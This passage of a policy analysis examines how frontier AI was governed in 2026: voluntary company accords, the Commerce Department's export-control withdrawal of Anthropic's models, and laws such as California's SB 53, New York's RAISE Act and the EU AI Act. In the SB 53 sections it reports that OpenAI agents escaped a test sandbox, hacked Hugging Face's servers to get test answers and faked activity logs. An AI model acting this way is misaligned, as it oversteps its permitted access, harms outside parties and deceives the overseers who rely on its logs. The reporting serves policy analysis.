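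The board committee and the standards have the same deadline, so the committee's first meeting will probably have no audit to discuss. The committee can do little more then than confirm that the company has a team, a contract and some new documents. The companies also commit less firmly to this deadline than to the other four, saying only that they "will aim to" hold the meeting by then. The committee's independence is hard to guarantee at a company with a dominant owner. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

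Still, the dates are an improvement. Nobody could have shown that a company was late under the September text. Now a reporter can ask all six companies on January 1 who their auditor is. If a company refused to answer, outsiders would have to guess, as they already do about the government's unpublished testing framework.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies have made promises like these before. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) explains that the commitments came under the principles of safety, security and trust, and that the companies agreed to start on them immediately. They promised, for example, to test their systems internally and externally before release. Nvidia and seven others joined that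 September, and Apple joined the following July, bringing the total to 16. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only Musk's had not joined the earlier commitments.

The eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House had no deadlines. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

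These scores measure conduct only indirectly, through disclosure. A company that guards its model weights well but tells nobody how would score zero, and secrecy about security is often sensible. The 16 companies also do very different work, and some promises fit a frontier developer much better than a company that mostly builds on other companies' models. The true rate of compliance is therefore probably above 53%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify. The 2026 accord does not appear to reflect this advice, since its audit reports go to the company's own board.

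### The Seoul promise to publish by a date

The closest precedent for the December deadlines is a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

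By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That 60% rate is somewhat better than federal agencies' record on rules that Congress orders, although a policy document is much easier to produce than a rule. All six companies in the 2026 accord, counting xAI for SpaceX, were among the 12. This is the best reason to expect them to produce their roadmaps and standards roughly on time as well.

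The case of xAI shows how little such a deadline can require. In February 2025 the company published a draft that applied only to future models, not those in use at the time, and promised a revision within three months. An official who counted documents at the Paris summit would have marked xAI as compliant. The revision came out in August, about three months late.

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own and reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This may be justified, since one company's restraint achieves less if its rivals show none. But the Seoul deadline only secured the publication of a framework and did not prevent changes to it a few months later. The "minimum internal standards" due in January 2027 can be changed in the same way, and outsiders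 may not see the changes.

### Holding companies to a promise indirectly

Courts will not order a company to hire an auditor just because it promised the president it would. But a public promise can create legal risk for the company if customers or investors relied on it and it turned out to be false.

Consumer protection law offers the most direct route to enforcing these pledges. The FTC can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes. Joining the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe, was voluntary, but once a company publicly promised to follow its principles, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. It also brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. A company that advertised its compliance with the AI accord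 without having hired an auditor would face a similar legal risk. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI vendor need to know who assessed it and what the assessment left out, which suggests that a false claim about an audit could matter to buyers.

The accord would be harder to enforce than the Privacy Shield, though, because it has no detailed principles to compare a company's conduct with. A company that only promised to "aim" for a board meeting has not misled anyone if it tried. The December dates also come from a White House statement about what the companies agreed, so a lawyer would want to find the same promise in the company's own words. The president can now fire the FTC's commissioners at will, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when he signed the accord. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse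 of AI.

Shareholders can sue a company, without the president's help, over false statements that affected the value of their shares. Courts tend to dismiss vague claims, such as a general commitment to safety, as sales talk, but they can check a claim to have hired an independent auditor by a certain date. The legal risk is greatest during an initial public offering, because the usual protection for forward-looking statements does not apply. Anthropic was preparing an offering when it signed the accord, and its prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" from the use of its products. Such warnings also protect the company, because it is harder for investors to claim they were misled about a risk it disclosed. Shareholders would also need to show a financial loss, and a missed board meeting is unlikely to cause one unless an accident follows.

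State attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer laws even if the White House objects. They have shown interest in frontier developers, most recently when California sued OpenAI in November 2026. However, plaintiffs don't seem to need the pledges. A class action over the Hugging Face hack, for example, relies on California's computer fraud law. A broken pledge would probably be more useful as supporting evidence than as the basis of such a case, because it would show that the company knew of a risk and had said it would act.

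The law firm WilmerHale urged companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It also advised them to check that their commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law. The firm expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas on how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It recommends that companies review their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

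This advice comes from a firm that sells help with investigations, and the firm predicts scrutiny rather than successful lawsuits. But a congressional investigation may be the most practical check on the accord. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, three days after the first deadlines. A committee could subpoena the audit contracts, the internal standards and eventually the auditors' reports without proving that anyone broke a law. It could also ask executives under oath whether they met the dates. Because lying to Congress is a crime, the companies' answers would carry a legal risk that the pledges do not.

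The advice may also lead companies to make weaker pledges. If stronger indirect enforcement makes precise promises legally risky but not vague ones, a careful company will prefer to promise less or use softer wording, at least while it remains free to promise nothing. The word "aim" in the pledge on board meetings is the kind of change a cautious lawyer would ask for, although nobody has reported who asked for it.

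## Emergency executive action on frontier models

The federal government can act against a frontier model within days if it uses a power Congress has already granted. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Executive Order 14409 set no deadline for either step, and its testing framework was not yet due. The government has not published the criteria it used, so outsiders can't tell whether it was right to act or would act again in a similar case.

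### The argument from speed

The best case for leaving frontier AI to the executive is that developers replace their best models within months, while Congress and the normal rulemaking process usually take much longer. Officials also see classified information, such as intelligence about a foreign government's hacking plans, that they can't discuss in a public comment period or an open hearing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) helps to quantify how much delay matters. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its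 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The table converts some typical delays into the time Anthropic would have needed for the same progress at its earlier pace.

| Delay | If progress is 1.3 times as fast | If 2 times | If 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (longest pre-release review under the 2026 order) | 39 days | 60 days | 90 days |
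| 60 days (the order's deadline for its testing framework) | 78 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| One year (a quick rule) | 16 months | 2 years | 3 years |
| Two years (a slow rule) | 31 months | 4 years | 6 years |

During a 60-day deadline, AI therefore makes about four months of progress at the old pace, which is inconvenient but probably manageable. During the year it takes to make a one-year rule, AI makes about two years of progress at that pace, so the rule is much more likely to be out of date when it takes effect.

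These figures are uncertain. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which would make a one-year delay equivalent to about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

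The pace could also rise further. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is fragile because it rests on only about a year of faster progress, but if it is even partly right, the table understates the harm from delay.

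A threshold that an agency ties to a particular benchmark score may be obsolete within months, but its procedure for deciding who tests a model and who sees the results could stay useful for years.

The METR assessment gives less support to the claim that officials are better informed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Some of the most important facts about frontier AI are therefore company secrets, and even an official with a high security clearance may not know them.

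Companies may also be slow to recognize a danger in their own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a reason to give somebody outside the company the power to step in, but also access to the company's data.

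### What happened in June

The government's intervention seems to have started when Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep people from using that model's hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the concern was that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an account in which an official said the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

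At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

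Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the government's reasons. The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

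The government also had an earlier chance to raise concerns. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch it tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations. It says none of the testers found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government has not published its own.

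On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5. The partners included organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the model available to the public. According to Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*, Commerce withdrew the original letter and both models returned on July 1 after 19 days offline.

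OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as the second letter. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, and it called this a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

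| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Form of the intervention | License requirement, by letter | Request |
| What the government wanted | No access for foreign nationals without a license | Release to selected partners first |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days, with a partial exemption after 14 | About 12 days |
| What outsiders don't know | The full evidence, and the standard for lifting the restriction | What officials tested, and the standard for approval |

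Neither intervention was part of the schedule in Trump's order. Commerce sent its first letter 10 days after he signed the order and 50 days before the testing framework was due. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the tests.

On the day of the letter, Commerce was 93 days late with its evaluation of state AI laws. Different parts of the department probably handled the two jobs, but the contrast suggests that the department can move quickly when senior officials want it to. Commerce evidently responded faster to an urgent complaint that reached a cabinet secretary than to a presidential deadline.

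### Whether Commerce had the power

The first letter was what export officials call an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

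Congress clearly granted the power to control exports, but it is doubtful that this power covers what Commerce did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the regulation concerns specific countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The letter also did not identify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but says a worldwide license requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

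It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on them since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it does not already have this power.

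Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by sending it enough questions, giving the laboratory access starts to resemble transferring the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that export rules already treat a similar case differently. Under those rules, a foreign national in the United States can receive a program's compiled code without this counting as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

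An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to cancel the directive. Commerce withdrew the letter eight days later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. If so, Commerce could use the same legal theory again without a judge having approved it.

The Commerce letter and the overdue FTC policy statement both rested on disputed legal claims, but unlike the statement, a notice to one company takes effect at once, with no public proposal or comment period. Anthropic complied before any court could consider the matter. Commerce needed its letter to work for only a few weeks, while a policy on state AI laws is of little use unless it survives a lawsuit.

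### Is this licensing?

Several analysts think the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order specifically disclaims one. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", even though he helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His main objection is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model approved. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

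The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees. It argues that, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, the steps together amount to a licensing regime even though no single step created one. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece in Lawfare that uses the same phrase, so the two count as one opinion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also describes the June actions as a de facto licensing scheme.

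Even without a threat, a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how this could happen under the June order. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can learn whether a model is covered only by dealing with the government. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. The article also considers that the framework might instead become irrelevant, because nothing forces a company to join.

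The word "licensing" is almost literally correct for Anthropic, since the letter imposed a license requirement. It fits OpenAI less well, because the company accepted a request and there is no public sign that the government threatened it, although an order had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. An ordinary licensing system would also have a published standard, a way to apply and a way to appeal. The government's approach in June was closer to a voluntary scheme backed by occasional, unpredictable compulsion. Two cases in one month, both resolved within three weeks, are not enough to show that every new model needs permission.

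Two commentators, writing before anyone knew how the government would treat Anthropic, disagreed about the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought that the order laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

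The events of June fit Heath's criticism better, because the government compelled a company through a confidential letter rather than through the order's tests and review period. They don't refute Olaizola Rosenblat, because nobody has yet tried making the order's process mandatory. Under a mandatory version with a fixed review period, Anthropic would at least have known when to expect an answer.

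### The administration's account

The administration presents its actions as a temporary security measure. The official quoted in Transformer said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which could happen in a few weeks. On this view, Commerce was giving defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers could use the model to find them. A senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem" and "doing a great job". White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president's team was working to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

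This account is plausible. The restriction ended within a few weeks, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back included organizations that defend critical infrastructure. A government that believed a model could help attackers break into hospitals or banks would have good reason to act before it finished writing a framework. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

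But the official explanation is hard to check, because nobody outside the government can tell which systems it strengthened in those 19 days. The White House also did not announce its clearinghouse for software flaws until almost two weeks after the models returned. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities, withdrawing Fable 5 gave defenders little extra protection, because attackers could have used OpenAI's model instead.

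The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other motives. The Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Brennan Center reports that allies of the administration have denied that the dispute influenced Commerce, but a published finding about the model's dangers would have been better evidence than a denial.

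### Is fast action reliable oversight?

The June interventions show that the executive can stop a frontier model quickly, which is valuable in an emergency, but not that it can oversee frontier models reliably. Reliable oversight should catch dangerous models consistently, not only when a competitor complains to the right official, and outsiders should be able to find out when the government has made a mistake. Commerce acted after Fable 5 was public, apparently on a tip, and the government has not published any standard that the model failed on June 12 and met on July 1.

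Intervening too late and intervening unnecessarily both do harm. Either the model was as dangerous as officials feared and the public was exposed to it until a letter arrived on a Friday evening, or it wasn't and Commerce cut off customers around the world unnecessarily. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball writes that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Faster progress probably shortens that period, so METR's estimate strengthens the case for quick decisions as well as for quick intervention.

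The interventions also worked against Trump's 2025 program for exporting American AI, because a foreign hospital or bank has less reason to rely on an American model that the government might suddenly withdraw. Ball told Axios that the government's willingness to remove the country's best models from foreign use without warning showed that the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers.

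The government may also lack the staff to use its power well. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials. The Center also asks what happens if the 30-day review ends before officials have finished testing, or if they and the developer still disagree about the risk. Developers can in theory go ahead anyway, but after June they know Commerce may send them a letter.

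The government could withhold the details of a dangerous technique and still publish the general standard for restricting a model, how long the restriction would last and the conditions for ending it. Mayer Brown describes one way to do this under existing export rules. Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and place models with those features in a temporary control category that all developers can see. This would take longer than sending a letter to one company but could take less time than a full rulemaking.

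Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law can still allow a fast response, because most of the delay in legislation comes before an emergency. Congress passed the export control law in 2018, and eight years later Commerce could use it to take two models offline in an evening.

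## Laws with deadlines as the alternative

Laws last longer than executive orders and are easier to enforce, but their deadlines aren't always met. California's law on frontier AI took effect on schedule in January 2026, because companies rather than agencies have to meet most of its deadlines. The European Union's AI Act depended on officials and standards bodies to produce supporting documents first. Those documents were late, and the EU agreed to postpone some of the law's main duties by up to 16 months. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

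### Deadlines for companies in California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The bill went from proposal to signature in less than nine months, less time than most federal rules take.

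Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
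- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, including a summary of the risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

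A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

These duties apply without an agency first writing a rule, so a slow agency can't delay them. They also go further than the companies' promises to the White House. A company can still write and change its own framework, but it has to follow the current version, publicly explain each major change and not mislead anyone about its compliance. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

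New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments brought the law closer to California's but kept some marked differences. The main ones are a shorter reporting deadline and a state office with the power to write rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose rulemaking and enforcement powers Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. The penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law before the March amendments.

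| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to update details | Mostly left to the legislature | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

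### What SB 53 missed in its first year

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

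Anyone could make this accusation because the law had required OpenAI to publish a standard it could be measured against. The White House's testing framework is unpublished, so it can't be used this way. But people can still disagree about what a published standard means, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did.

SB 53 failed in a harder case in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to a cybersecurity test after escaping from an isolated testing environment. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't have to be reported either. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

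Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the law could miss such an event. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
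2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.
3. The way it did so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not intend an attack on a real company. The first condition was uncertain when they wrote in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

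A 15-day deadline does little if it doesn't cover the most important events. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption is reasonable for security details, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether companies file on time. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary of incidents each year. The 2027 summary will be the first evidence of whether California's own officials meet the deadlines in SB 53, though it may be almost empty if no incident crossed the threshold in 2026.

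### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, more general laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance statute concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

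Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

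The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53, although the total depends on how the court counts violations. The court order matters more to the public than the money because, if Bonta wins, a judge can make OpenAI improve its testing environment and punish it for not complying, whereas no court can enforce a promise to the White House.

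Bonta's power to demand answers has proved more useful in this case than SB 53's reporting duty, which covers only events that fit a narrow definition. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued 47 days later. In that time, Xinhua reports, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, which SB 53's reporting system had not revealed. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint still accuses OpenAI of withholding the details and answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material.

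A lawsuit is still a poor substitute for a deadline. This one began four months after the attack, depended on an attorney general willing to bring it, and could take years to decide. It also concerns only one company, while the other developers remain under the same reporting law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the largest test so far of deadlines in an AI law. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, had to comply from August 2, 2025. Companies with "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, originally had until August 2, 2026.

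The Act described many of these duties only in outline, so three sets of documents had to fill in the details:

| Document | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025, 69 days late |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 30, 2025, under a request from the European Commission | Still unfinished in autumn 2025, when the standards bodies were aiming for late 2026 |
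| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | The Commission missed the date |

All three EU documents were late. That record is no better than that of American agencies, which miss slightly more than half of the deadlines Congress sets for their rules. Three documents are too few for a proper comparison, but they do show that a statutory deadline does not ensure that difficult work is finished on time.

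The delays had very different consequences. The code of practice is voluntary, and signing it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it in several drafts, with comments from about 1,000 participants, so part of the 69-day delay was spent on consultation. The code still came out 23 days before the duties it explains took effect, which they did on time. If the code wasn't ready by August 2, 2025, the Act allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself, so companies had little to gain from dragging out the talks.

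No such fallback worked in time for high-risk systems. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without those standards, companies would have had to interpret the law's general terms themselves and risk a fine if they got them wrong. Industry groups and several governments asked for more time, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or by a final date at the latest.

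The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 their negotiators agreed to delay the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as machinery by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. Fixed dates are better for companies that have to plan. The Commission's version would have had the same weakness as the FCC's deadline in Trump's December 2025 order, which can't start to run until another agency finishes its work.

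The deal left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has therefore kept its main dates for frontier models, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, to receive safety information that American officials lack. They point out that the Act lets the EU share this information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

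The postponement shows that a statute can change faster than people often assume. Negotiators reached an agreement less than six months after the Commission's proposal. But institutions with different interests had to agree in public view, and they set new dates that anyone can look up.

### Mistakes that a law locks in

A common objection to legislating on AI is that lawmakers will get something wrong and then be unable to fix it. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write better rules.

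In practice, SB 53 fixed what counts as evidence, because its annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and it does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. But that review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

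Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. Three legislatures may now have to correct the mistake separately.

Still, the gap in SB 53 came from caution rather than haste. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. But the audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a legal right to examine the company. METR's investigators had to agree with OpenAI on what they would examine, and they did not assess how well its safeguards had worked.

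Political support for a correction can also appear quickly. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company may want a stricter law for its own reasons, such as expecting one anyway or wanting its competitors to face the same costs, but its support still makes the change easier to pass.

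### Standing powers with details that agencies can update

Congress could avoid some of these problems by writing the lasting parts into a statute, such as who must report, who may inspect and who pays, and having an agency update the technical details. Arnold and Llerena recommend this for incident reporting. They want a narrow power to write rules on what companies must report, and a power to investigate when a first report isn't enough. To keep costs down, a company could send a short notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards.

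Partial precedents include the law that gave NIST's cybersecurity work a permanent basis and the fee program behind the Food and Drug Administration's review deadlines. Congress has to renew the fee program every five years, which gives it a regular chance to fix mistakes. The Commerce Department's office for testing AI models began without a statute of its own and has been renamed twice. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the office's mission, staffing and independence have changed.

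The agency would need a clear grant of power from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no federal agency has the authority to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their statutes. Commerce took two models offline in June 2026 without a new law, but no court has ruled on whether it had the authority to do so.

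Even with that authority, an agency that follows the ordinary procedure may be too slow. Mark and Scher add up the steps for a significant rule:

- up to 90 days for the White House to review the proposal;
- 30 to 60 days for public comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule;
- up to 90 more days for the White House to review the final version.

A 60-day comment period brings the total to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule, answer every comment or defend the rule in court. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 240 days would bring about as much progress as 16 months did before.

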